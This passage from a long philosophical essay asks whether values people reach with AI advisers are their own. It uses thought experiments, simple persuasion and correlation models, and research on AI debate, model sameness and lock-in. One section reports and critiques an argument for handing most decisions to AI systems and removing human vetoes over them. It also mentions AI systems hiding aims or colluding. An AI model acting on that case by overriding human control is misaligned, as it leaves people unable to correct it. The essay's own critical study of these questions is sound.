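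Fantl answers that a person can reasonably dismiss an objection without being able to say what is wrong with it. Most people who see a clever proof that 2 equals 1 are right to conclude that it contains a mistake, even if they can't find one, because everything else they know about numbers counts against it. Ines could try this in version C. She has always been certain that a date can't reduce how much a person counts, so she might conclude that any argument against this must contain a mistake. But she also spent years ranking the living first, and the other adviser would have started from that. In version D she can't use Fantl's answer, because she doesn't know which of her convictions support the conclusion.

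Ballantyne has a separate argument about evidence that a person has good reason to think exists but hasn't examined. It fits Ines better because anyone can hear the opposing case by booking the other adviser, so she doesn't have to imagine an undiscovered philosopher.

### Possible error and probable error

Roger White doubts that contingency adds anything to the ordinary problem of disagreement. *Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova 2016) describes White's variant of Cohen's story, in which Harvard has no graduate students but Cohen has good reason to believe that any it did have would side with Quine. White grants that Cohen should still worry, but suggests that the worry is about disagreement, perhaps because Quine's clever colleagues would be making a strong case. He also resists the demand that people justify their reasoning by something independent of it. Nobody could do that for all their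 reasoning at once, so the demand would leave people unable to trust anything they believe.

Vavova agrees that contingency alone is no reason for doubt, but thinks it can be evidence of error. In her main example, you read some data on pet therapy for elderly patients as part of an experiment and conclude that it works. The experimenters then tell you that they used hidden images to make half the participants misread the data this way, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply that you must have been in the other half because pet therapy does work. Each experimenter knows that she too might have been influenced like this, as anyone might, but she has no particular reason to think she was, whereas you have a 50 percent chance of having been misled.

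Vavova therefore proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good *independent* reason to think they are mistaken about it. An independent reason is one that does not rely on the belief or on the arguments for it. This requirement is weaker than the one White rejects, because people may keep a belief when they have no independent evidence either way.

Under this principle, Cohen has to revise his view. By his own account, the two schools were equally good at training philosophers, yet their students reached opposite conclusions. If the question has a right answer, one group is wrong, and he has no independent reason to think it is the other group. He could keep his view if he knew, for example, that Quine was so charismatic that students believed whatever he said, while the leading philosopher at Oxford was dull.

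Ines is in much the same position. Suppose exactly one of the two views is correct, either adviser would certainly have convinced her, and chance decided which one she got. She was then as likely to end up believing in equal concern if it was false as if it was true. Her being convinced is therefore no evidence for it, and if she has nothing else to go on, she should return to whatever confidence she had before the month began. If she learned that the other adviser worked for a company that profits from burying nuclear waste, she would have an independent reason to trust her own adviser.

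A person might have held different values if she had had a different adviser. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would have told her not to worry. If she has good reasons for her values, she can count herself lucky to have met the adviser who gave her those reasons. Vavova replies that someone who discovered that a hypnotist had given him a belief could say the same.

### Doubting a value that is one's own

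A person can lose confidence in a value without losing the value or discovering that it belongs to someone else. Cohen's parents were communists, and he was a committed egalitarian. He admits that his confidence would be shaken if he met a long-lost twin who had grown up in a moderate home and was untroubled by some inequality. But it would be strange to conclude that his egalitarianism had really been his parents', since he had defended it for decades and knew the objections better than most of its critics.

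The reverse is possible too. If a surgeon had a long, proven record of implanting only correct values, Ines could wake up in version E with excellent grounds for confidence in the value but hardly any claim to it as her own.

The existence of the second adviser can make her less confident in her values without making them less her own. Whether it does make them less her own depends on how that adviser would have persuaded her. If it would have had to lie, she has learned only that a good liar could deceive her, which is true of nearly everyone. If it would have used a bad argument that she couldn't have told from a good one, her agreement didn't depend on the quality of the reasons, which weakens her claim that the values are her own.

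The case is harder if both advisers would have argued honestly and well. Ines believes that dates don't matter and that people owe more to those they live among. One adviser would have built on the first belief and the other on the second. Either way, the value she reached would have grown from something she already believed, so it would be hers to that extent, but the adviser would have determined which belief prevailed.

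### The order of arguments

If she heard both advisers in turn and read every relevant book, it might no longer matter where she began.

The order could still matter. Suppose Ines reads a memoir by a nurse who devoted her life to the patients in front of her, and then hears the argument about dates. She may admire the argument but decide that it leaves out what matters most. If she hears the argument first, she may find the memoir moving but a little parochial. She ends up with the same information either way, but with a different outlook. Her final values depend on the order in which she met the arguments and experiences, which is called *path dependence*. Because of self-ratification, asking each resulting Ines which order was best wouldn't settle the question.

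The paths may still lead to many of the same conclusions. If every version of Ines that could reasonably count as well informed thinks it is wrong to bury leaking waste under a future city, she can rely on that conclusion more than on a view that only some of them share.

### A simple model

Some arithmetic shows how the strength of persuasion changes what a person's view depends on. Let 0 mean that people in the far future don't count at all, and 100 that they count as much as the living. People start at 20 or 80, and each has an adviser who aims at 0 or 100. A number *k*, between 0 and 1, measures how far the adviser moves them towards its target:

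end view = (1 − *k*) × start + *k* × target

| | Adviser aims at 0 | Adviser aims at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.2, start at 20 | 16 | 36 |
| *k* = 0.2, start at 80 | 64 | 84 |
| *k* = 0.9, start at 20 | 2 | 92 |
| *k* = 0.9, start at 80 | 8 | 98 |

With the weaker advisers, the starting view makes a difference of 48 points and the adviser makes a difference of 20. With the stronger ones, the starting view makes a difference of 6 points and the adviser makes a difference of 90. The two matter equally when *k* is 0.375. Above that value, which adviser a person had is a better predictor of her view than what she used to think.

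This is an illustration, and nobody has measured *k* for anything like Ines's month. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested moved people by about 13 points, and most of that effect faded. For someone who started at 20 and heard a case for 100, a 13-point shift would be a *k* of about 0.16. The formula leaves out nearly everything that the accounts of ownership are about. It gives the same result for a lie and a proof. It treats everyone as equally persuadable and ignores people who hold their view more firmly when pressed or who choose an adviser they already agree with. It also treats the starting view as the person's own contribution, although earlier influences produced that too.

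### Parents, friends and books

An obvious reply to that last omission is that all values are contingent in this way. Ines got her old view from her parents, a few friends and whatever was in the school library, and a different family would have given her a different view. If a value isn't her own because it depends on which adviser she had, then by the same reasoning none of her values have ever been her own.

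The reply is right that contingency can't be the fault, and the model supports this up to a point. Suppose ten people influence Ines one after another, each with a *k* of only 0.2. The 60-point difference between starting at 20 and starting at 80 shrinks to about 6 by the end, so a normal upbringing can erase a starting point almost as completely as one very powerful adviser.

But none of the ten controls the result. The last adviser can change Ines's final view by at most 20 points by aiming at 100 instead of 0, and the first by less than 3. If they have different aims, her final view is a mixture that none of them chose. A single adviser at *k* = 0.9 decides nearly everything. Friends and relatives who disagree also help her compare and criticise what each of them tells her, which the model doesn't capture.

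A second difference is that the adviser may be trying to instil particular values. The novelist whose book changed Ines's life had never heard of her and might be dismayed by what she took from it. Parents do try to pass on particular values, but they are usually bad at it. In Kokotajlo (2020), *Persuasion Tools*, the AI researcher Wei Dai imagines systems in which a user could enter any conclusion, including a moral one, and get the arguments for it that a chosen audience would find most convincing. Kokotajlo himself expects such tools and the defences against them to improve gradually, so that public reasoning gets worse but does not collapse.

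The adviser can also notice Ines's objections and try a different argument. A book gives every reader the same words, so a stubborn objection survives and shapes what she ends up thinking. Even a weak adviser becomes a strong persuader by persisting, because ten conversations with a *k* of 0.2 and the same target have the combined effect of one with a *k* of 0.89. Ines's stubbornness then affects how long it takes to persuade her, but not what she ends up thinking.

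Good teachers also adjust to a pupil's objections, but they would abandon their conclusion if an objection turned out to be right. Ines should worry about a single source that has fixed on a conclusion and keeps adjusting until she accepts it, because her own judgement then has almost no effect on the result.

Some upbringings combine all three features. The elders who taught Daniel that outsiders' books were sinful kept him from hearing other views, knew what they wanted him to believe, and had years to work on his doubts. Many people would hesitate to call the resulting values his own, so the comparison with upbringing doesn't always help the adviser's case.

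### When every able adviser agrees

Now suppose that Ines was wrong about the busy adviser, and that it and every other adviser of similar ability would also have argued for equal concern. In the model, every target is then 100. With *k* at 0.9, people who start at 20 finish at 92, and people who start at 80 finish at 98. Cohen's puzzle doesn't arise, because the result doesn't depend on which adviser anyone had. But people's starting views still change where they finish by only 6 points, as before.

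It may be harmless that Ines's starting view has little effect on where she ends up. Children's first guesses at seven times eight have almost no effect on what they believe after a year of school, and nobody thinks they have lost anything. If able advisers agree because the reasons are good, and Ines can follow those reasons, her starting view has disappeared for the same good reason as the children's guesses.

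The advisers could also agree because they all share a mistake. Vavova points out that if a dictator brainwashed everyone, the lack of dissent would not be reassuring. Ines would need to know whether the advisers reached their view independently, and whether any of them would have noticed if it were false. Ten advisers with the same training may amount to one source, and this matters even more when a whole society consults them.

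Values also differ from multiplication if, as Wolf thinks, reason sometimes leaves more than one acceptable choice. People could then reasonably weigh the distant future differently according to what they have lived through and whom they love. If all of them finish between 92 and 98, the advisers have removed differences that no argument ruled out. Ines might have no reason to doubt her value and still find that it reflects little of her own experience and attachments.

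### Hearing both sides

If the problem is that Ines heard only one of two able advisers, she could go and hear the other. She could then look for flaws in the second adviser's argument instead of guessing at them.

Experiments on factual questions give some support to this. Carro and colleagues found that reading a debate between two AI systems made people's judgements more accurate, but dealing with a single AI advocate did not. After people had heard both sides, their more confident judgements were also more often correct: 75 percent of those made with at least 85 percent confidence were right, compared with 61 percent overall. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compared the same two arrangements on claims about COVID-19, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical views. Debate made them more accurate, led to fewer harmful reversals of belief, and brought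 their confidence closer to how often they were right.

These questions had known answers, so the researchers could see whether debate helped. There is no known answer to how much future people matter, so Ines wouldn't be able to tell whether a debate had moved her towards the truth or away from it.

The order in which someone hears the advisers could also decide which values they end up with. In the model, suppose Ines starts at 20 and hears both advisers, each with a *k* of 0.9. If the one aiming at 100 speaks last, she finishes at about 90, and if it speaks first, at about 9. Changing the order makes a difference of 100 × *k*² points, which is only 4 when *k* is 0.2 but 81 when it is 0.9. Taking turns therefore helps least when the advisers are most powerful. The formula builds in this advantage for the last speaker, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), which used subjective questions,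 also found that debates in which the two sides took turns favoured the second debater. Carro and colleagues had their debaters write at the same time for this reason.

Speaking at the same time doesn't stop the better arguer from winning. Ines might try to make the contest fair by using two copies of one system, but *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* also found that language models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed, so the side the system favoured would have an advantage. Letting the copies choose their sides would be no better, since models tended to favour positions that matched the judge's beliefs, and both copies might argue for what Ines already believed.

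Ines can find out how much skill and order matter by having the advisers swap sides and change who speaks last. If equal concern is the more convincing view in every arrangement, neither the arguer nor the order explains its success. Ines can't hear the debate afresh each time, but her friends could each hear a different arrangement and report their verdicts separately. Carro and colleagues found some support for keeping the verdicts separate. When they combined people's individual judgements by majority vote, the groups were right 43 percent of the time before reading a debate and 63 percent afterwards. Discussing the debate as a group added nothing to what people had gained from reading it. A false view could still win every time if people find it naturally appealing, so it would help if the friends didn't all share Ines's outlook.

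Suppose the friends split evenly, and each had sided with whichever adviser spoke last. Ines would then have good reason to be less sure of her value, and more debate of the same kind wouldn't help her. She could leave the question open, or decide how much weight to give people she will never meet, knowing she could have decided otherwise. If she then chose equal concern, her children could fairly say she might be wrong, but they would find it harder to say the adviser had chosen for her.

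## Civilizations that reflect with shared advisers

If Ines's friends all consult the same adviser, their separate verdicts are weaker evidence for her than they seem. A civilization could have the same problem. Some philosophers hope that humanity will one day spend a very long time working out what it values, with help from AI, before doing anything it can't undo.

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known description of this period, which he calls the *long reflection*, in *The Precipice* (2020). In a passage quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*, he writes that once humanity is safe from extinction and comparable disasters, we can "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire". According to *Long reflection*, proposals for how long the period should last range from centuries to millions of years.

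William MacAskill had already described the idea in interviews, which MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. Since humanity might survive for billions of years, he compares this to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. People would settle as little as possible in advance, even about how to do moral philosophy.

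In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill gave AI systems a large part in moral reflection. They would do moral philosophy, supply arguments, and perhaps create new experiences that could inform people's judgement. People would still decide what is right, or would hand over decisions gradually. He thought it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

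MacAskill has since generalized the idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) treats the long reflection as one possible form of *viatopia*, a state of society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Such a society would keep many futures possible and arrange its deliberations so that better arguments win over time.

If a few AI systems supply most of the arguments, they will be engaged in lopsided persuasion with nearly everyone. Even if the systems were honest and careful, and their listeners endorsed the result, it would still be an open question whether the civilization had arrived at values of its own.

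### Three things collective ownership could mean

A civilization's values here are the priorities that guide its shared decisions, such as whether to settle other stars and what to do there. Calling these priorities the civilization's own might mean that each member's values are their own, that the civilization controlled the procedure that produced the priorities, or that the priorities reflect the differences among its members, so that a different population would have reached different ones.

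People can own their values without having controlled how they reached them. Suppose ten billion people each hear the short, sound argument from version C and follow every step. By most of the accounts discussed so far, each of them owns her new value. Suppose also that the company behind the adviser chose which questions people would consider, in what order, and when the reflection would end. It might have closed the debate a week after everyone heard about equal concern and a year before anyone would have discussed special duties. The company would then have decided what humanity would do, even though it deceived nobody.

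Even without such a company, people's individual values don't determine their collective ones. Suppose a civilization votes on whether to ban settling the nearest stars. One third of the voters think that future people count equally and that settlement would harm them, so they favour the ban. Another third also think that future people count equally, but expect settlement to do them no harm. The last third expect harm but give future people too little weight to justify a ban. Two-thirds accept that future people count equally, and two-thirds expect harm, but only one third want the ban. If the civilization votes on the two premises and draws the conclusion, it bans settlement. If it votes on the ban directly, it doesn't. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The voters' opinions are the same either way, so whoever chooses the voting method can determine the outcome.

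Even if each member's values are their own, the outcome may not reflect the differences between members. Suppose there are several reasonable ways to weigh the distant future, as Wolf's view allows, and one adviser gives everyone a good case for the same one. Each listener understands the case and would have noticed a bad step. But a population of nurses, of engineers, or of people who had just lived through a war would have reached the same result, even though their different lives could reasonably have led them to different ones.

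This loss matters only where more than one answer is reasonable. Nobody should want the rejection of slavery, for example, to depend on how many slaveholders' children took part.

A civilization can also own the procedure without its members owning their values. For example, its members could debate freely and vote, by a fair majority, to have surgeons give everyone the values of a revered saint. They would have controlled the procedure, but after the surgery each of them would be in the position of Ines in version E.

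### Ten billion people and ten judgements

MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. If they didn't, he says, he would be more suspicious of the idea that there is a moral fact to find. Their convergence would be stronger evidence of such a fact the more independent their judgements were.

Suppose *n* people each estimate something, and each estimate has an error with the same typical size. If the errors are independent, they tend to cancel out, and the variance of the average (a measure of how far it is likely to be from the truth) is the variance of one estimate divided by *n*. If each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ. The group's average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent judgements:

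effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

| People | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 billion | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

If people's errors have a correlation of even 0.1, ten billion people together are no more accurate than ten independent ones. Adding people cancels out their individual errors but not the ones they share. MacAskill's 10,000 years of debate wouldn't help either, unless the debate exposed the shared errors.

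The formula assumes that every pair has the same correlation and that the question has a right answer. Because ρ is the correlation between errors, agreement alone doesn't show that errors are correlated. People who all say that seven times eight is 56 agree because they are all right. Nobody can measure ρ directly for moral questions, because that would require knowing the answers.

Whether people's values are independent of one another is a separate question, though, from whether those values are their own. Twins who grew up together might think through a question in separate rooms and make the same mistake. Their agreement should count as little more than one opinion, but each twin reached her conclusion herself. If surgeons gave ten thousand patients values drawn by a separate lottery for each, the patients' values would be fully independent of one another but would not be their own.

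A low effective number is therefore a reason for a civilization to be less confident in its conclusions. It also bears on ownership when people's views are correlated because an adviser removed differences that reason would have allowed to remain. Inaccuracy and lack of ownership may need different remedies. For example, ten outside experts with unusual training could make the civilization's judgement more accurate without making it any more the civilization's own.

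### How alike the advisers are

Shared errors would matter less if people could choose among AI systems that differed from one another. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for such differences in answers to questions with no single right answer. They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 language models answer every request 50 times. They compared the answers using software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. A similarity score near 1 means that two texts are nearly alike.

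In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers was 0.71 to 0.82, whereas answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Most of the models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it. Two models from the same company produced identical mottos for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may not produce real diversity if their training overlaps.

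Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Among the original answers, they measured the similarity of pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but it is much smaller than it first looked.

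The original study also did not compare the models with people. Humans have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may have reproduced a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect answers from people but stopped because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions. Their suspicion suggests that it may become hard to find people whose answers language models haven't affected.

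The researchers also asked fifteen other models for metaphors, and 80.5 percent of the answers about time still mentioned a river. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the answers varied more and the most common idea appeared less often, but the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly. So a user who asks for something unusual can get more varied answers, but most people will probably get the usual one.

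These results don't give a value for ρ, because a similarity of 0.8 between two texts doesn't imply a correlation of 0.8 between two errors. A system that compares time to a river might still give unusual moral advice. Lyu and colleagues gave opposite principles to two chatbots built on the same model, and the chatbots pushed people's moral judgements apart, so advisers can differ if someone designs them to.

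Jiang and colleagues also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that people often disagreed about which were good. They then tested reward models, which developers use to score answers during training. The models' scores matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed. If training favours one answer where people are evenly split, an adviser may learn to prefer it for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

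### When the adviser learns from its listeners

AI systems also learn from the people they advise. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models one adviser shared by many users who are all trying to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user makes her own observations over time and also hears the adviser's estimate, which is based on what the users believe. The users treat this estimate as independent information, so they count their own earlier opinions again.

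Whether this does lasting harm depends on how much the adviser and its users trust each other. Let *N* − 1 be the number of users, λ₁ the weight that the adviser gives each user's reported belief, and λ₂ the weight that each user gives the adviser's. If (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, new observations eventually bring everyone to the truth. If the product is greater than 1, the repeated opinions grow faster than the evidence, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 users, setting both weights just above 0.1 is enough to cause this.

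Qiu and colleagues point out that the weight given to each person usually shrinks as a group grows, so a large population is not bound to go wrong. Suppose the adviser divides a total weight of 1 equally among its users. Then (*N* − 1)λ₁ equals 1 for any population size. The group goes wrong only if λ₂ exceeds 1, which means that people trust the adviser's reported belief more than their own, as many would under lopsided persuasion.

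The theorem shows only that the group won't settle on exactly the right value, so its "false" belief might be off by a tiny amount. Above the threshold, the earliest observations have the most influence, so the size of the error depends on how misleading they were. In a civilization, the views that happened to be common when people began consulting the adviser could shape what their descendants believed long afterwards, even if nobody intended it.

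Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process with 100 copies of a language model playing members of the public. Another copy played an authority that read everyone's views and broadcast a summary. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for future generations, the group moved towards one extreme and stayed there. However, a single model played everyone, and the researchers told the simulated people how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence. The simulation therefore shows how such a process could work, but it doesn't show how people would behave.

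Their evidence from real users is mixed. They analysed a year of messages that some 167,000 people sent to OpenAI's models through one website, and measured how varied the concepts in them were. Among concepts related to morality, politics and religion, variety fell over time for users of GPT-4 but rose for users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two results were statistically significant.

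The researchers call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why variety fell when new versions arrived. The evidence also comes from what people typed, and someone who discusses fewer moral topics with a chatbot may have as many moral views as before and may discuss the rest with friends.

### A people examining what it was taught

Whole societies have taken in ideas from far more powerful teachers before. Missionaries and colonial schools in Africa taught in European languages and brought European ideas about God, mind and truth. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who studied in Ghana and at Oxford, argued for *conceptual decolonization* in *Toward Decolonizing African Philosophy and Religion* (1998). He wanted African philosophers to stop absorbing foreign ways of thinking without examining them, and to use the concepts in their own languages.

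His method was to take an idea he had learned in English, think it through in his own language, and see whether it still made sense. He often used Akan, his first language. In Akan, to say that something exists is to say that it is there, at some place. This makes the Christian doctrine that God created the world out of nothing very hard to state, because without any places there would be nowhere for anything to be. A European philosopher may also ask whether truth consists in corresponding to the facts. Because Akan expresses both "is true" and "is a fact" by saying that something is so, the theory becomes the statement that what is so is so.

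Wiredu didn't conclude that the doctrine or the theory was false, since an idea might fail in Akan because Akan lacks something English has. He thought philosophers should then look for considerations that make sense in both languages. He also didn't reject ideas for being foreign or accept them for being African. In *Philosophy and an African Culture* (1980), he criticised authoritarian habits in traditional life and urged Africans to adopt scientific methods of inquiry.

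On this approach, a belief's origin is a reason to examine it, and a belief that survives examination can belong to the people who examined it. A Ghanaian Christian who has thought through the doctrine of creation in both languages and still accepts it has made it her own in a way that a pupil reciting a catechism has not. Colonial rule was a great wrong to her society whether or not she accepts the doctrine.

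The method requires a standpoint that the teachers didn't supply, and even a people's own language may not provide one. Wiredu recounts a story from the Ugandan poet and scholar Okot p'Bitek about Italian priests who asked a group of Acholi elders in 1911 who had created them. The elders' language had no separate word for creating, so the question became who had moulded them. They said they didn't know, but the priests insisted on an answer, and one elder remembered a hostile spirit said to mould people by giving them a hunched back. The priests then preached that this spirit was God the Father. Someone who later examined Christian doctrine in that language would have been using a word whose meaning the missionaries had already changed.

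### Advisers that ask questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Philipp Koralus proposes that AI systems should help people examine ideas instead of steering them towards conclusions. His model is a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student has faced the main questions on a subject and can answer them, but doesn't try to convert her. A novice may not be able to tell what the tutor thinks. The two may end up disagreeing while both hold views that would survive further questioning. Koralus thinks views people reach this way are their own, because a question can change someone's judgement by her own standards, no matter who asks it.

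Koralus also argues that science and markets correct their mistakes because many people try different things and respond to what happens, without anyone deciding the result centrally. If most people made decisions through an AI system with a fixed picture of the world, they would see less of the options that picture ruled out and be less likely to discover that it was wrong. He adds that a civilization that only administered inherited textbooks might no longer *know* their contents, even if every word was correct.

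So he wants people to own and control their AI systems, keep their deliberations private, and choose among competing sets of questions that different communities have found worth asking. It is unclear whether MacAskill would go this far. According to Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, MacAskill suggests that AI systems could help users reflect on their values and opposes having them promote a particular moral view.

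Koralus's proposal addresses two meanings of collective ownership. People keep control of the procedure, and since the tutor allows different answers, the outcome can reflect their differences. Its weakness is that whoever chooses the questions also has power, and Koralus grants that a tutor's own view guides which questions the student explores. When thousands of tutors disagree, one will raise a question that another leaves out, but if ten billion people have copies of the same tutor, a question it leaves out could stay missing, much as special duties did in version B.

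A market in sets of questions would help only if people sometimes chose questions they found uncomfortable. Daniel's elders would have chosen a set that left out the question of whether outsiders' books were sinful.

### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that people should eventually give most important decisions to AI systems that reason carefully about ethics and change their priorities when they find good arguments. Such systems, on this view, could be wiser and kinder than people and act quickly enough to keep up with a rapidly changing world. Bentham's Bulldog would hand over these decisions only after strong evidence that the systems are not hiding other aims, reason well about philosophy, and have made smaller decisions well.

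Such systems might lead humanity to values that people today would find alien. Bentham's Bulldog argues that this is no special objection to handing over to them, because values change enormously over long periods anyway. Preventing this would mean locking in present values, as if the ancient Egyptians had bound every later society to theirs. If nobody guides the change, the values that last will be the ones that spread best. On this view, it is better for values to change through careful reflection.

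This is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep human values as they are. It also shows that the alternative is less appealing than it seems, since a civilization whose values were simply the ones that spread fastest wouldn't have governed itself either. But it doesn't show that values are equally one's own however they change. Ines would probably have changed some of her values over the next twenty years anyway, but that doesn't justify what the surgeon did.

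Bentham's Bulldog also argues against having people decide with AI advice. A beginner with a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make his play worse, and people with a veto over wiser AI systems would similarly block the corrections they most needed. For example, they might ignore advice to take the suffering of wild animals seriously. But Carlsen and the beginner both want to win, whereas people who disagree about wild animals have different aims. Overruling them replaces their aim instead of serving it. Even if the new aim were correct, the civilization wouldn't hold it, as in version E, except that here nobody would even have changed people's minds.

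Someone who cares more about having correct values than about whether those values are their own can accept this. In a later interview with Forethought, the essay's author leans towards telling AI systems to do what is objectively good rather than what people would want on reflection. The essay also argues that the stakes could outweigh any loss of human control, because nearly all future beings may be digital minds, and people might neglect them. If digital minds do make up nearly all future beings, they would be members of the civilization too, and a procedure that excluded them wouldn't be the civilization's own.

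The essay leaves room for people's differences by proposing that, if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act as a parliament of the views people would hold after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would then think the best world is the one with the most total welfare, that view would get half the seats. The essay also considers a bargain in which people keep the solar system and AI systems decide how to use everything beyond it.

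The parliament would represent only the differences in values that remain after people reflect. If everyone reflected with the same adviser, that adviser might have decided most of the seats in advance, and a different adviser would have produced a different parliament. People would also have to agree on what makes reflection ideal. The approval of those who had gone through it couldn't settle that question, because the reflection itself could have produced their approval (self-ratification).

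### Several advisers, more time, a way back

Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require AI systems from several companies to agree on a plan before it goes ahead, with outside investigators checking for collusion. This protects people from a company that builds its own interests into its system, but it protects them less from error if the systems tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a very large population is split equally among five advisers, and the errors of people who share an adviser have a correlation of 0.1. If people with different advisers make independent errors, the effective number of independent judgements is 50, compared with 10 if everyone shared one adviser. If their errors have a correlation of 0.08, it is only about 12.

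Requiring the advisers to agree also does little to preserve differences among people, since everyone would hear about the same plan. The advisers' disagreements are more useful for helping people reach values that are their own. If capable and honest systems reach different conclusions, that is some evidence that reasoning alone doesn't settle the question, and people could then decide it for themselves, at different times and in different ways. MacAskill suggests something like this when he imagines some parts of civilization pursuing art and flourishing while others pursue pure bliss.

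More time would let people question the advisers, raise children who disagree with them, and notice questions nobody had asked. But it would also give a persistent adviser longer to influence them. In the simple model of Ines's advisers, suppose one adviser moves everyone by 1 percent of the remaining distance each year, and each generation starts with its parents' views. After 500 years, less than 1 percent of the original differences would remain, and after 10,000 years, effectively none would. So a slower pace protects people's ownership of their values only if something keeps producing new differences, such as periods without advisers or communities that develop their own questions.

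Waiting also has risks. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* considers how the plan could go wrong if people carried it out badly. For example, somebody would have to stop impatient groups from settling the stars in the meantime, and an authority strong enough to do that everywhere for thousands of years could also decide when the reflection was over and what it had concluded.

Keeping decisions reversible seems to be the most modest safeguard. Bentham's Bulldog recommends it if people hand control to AI systems early, and suggests a legal process for taking that control back. This would limit what the AI systems could do against people's wishes, much as Ines's right to stop limited her adviser. It would also let a civilization act on urgent matters before finishing its moral philosophy. But some decisions, such as sending out probes that nobody can catch, can't be made reversible.

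A right to reverse a decision is also useless if nobody wants to use it. People who grew up with the advisers' values would probably approve of them, and might see the old objections as prejudices. After a few centuries of leaving moral questions to AI systems, they might be out of practice at answering them. The civilization would need some members who could still argue for going back, and these could come from communities that kept their distance from the shared advisers. But a community that forbade its children to hear the advisers' arguments would be treating those children as the elders treated Daniel.
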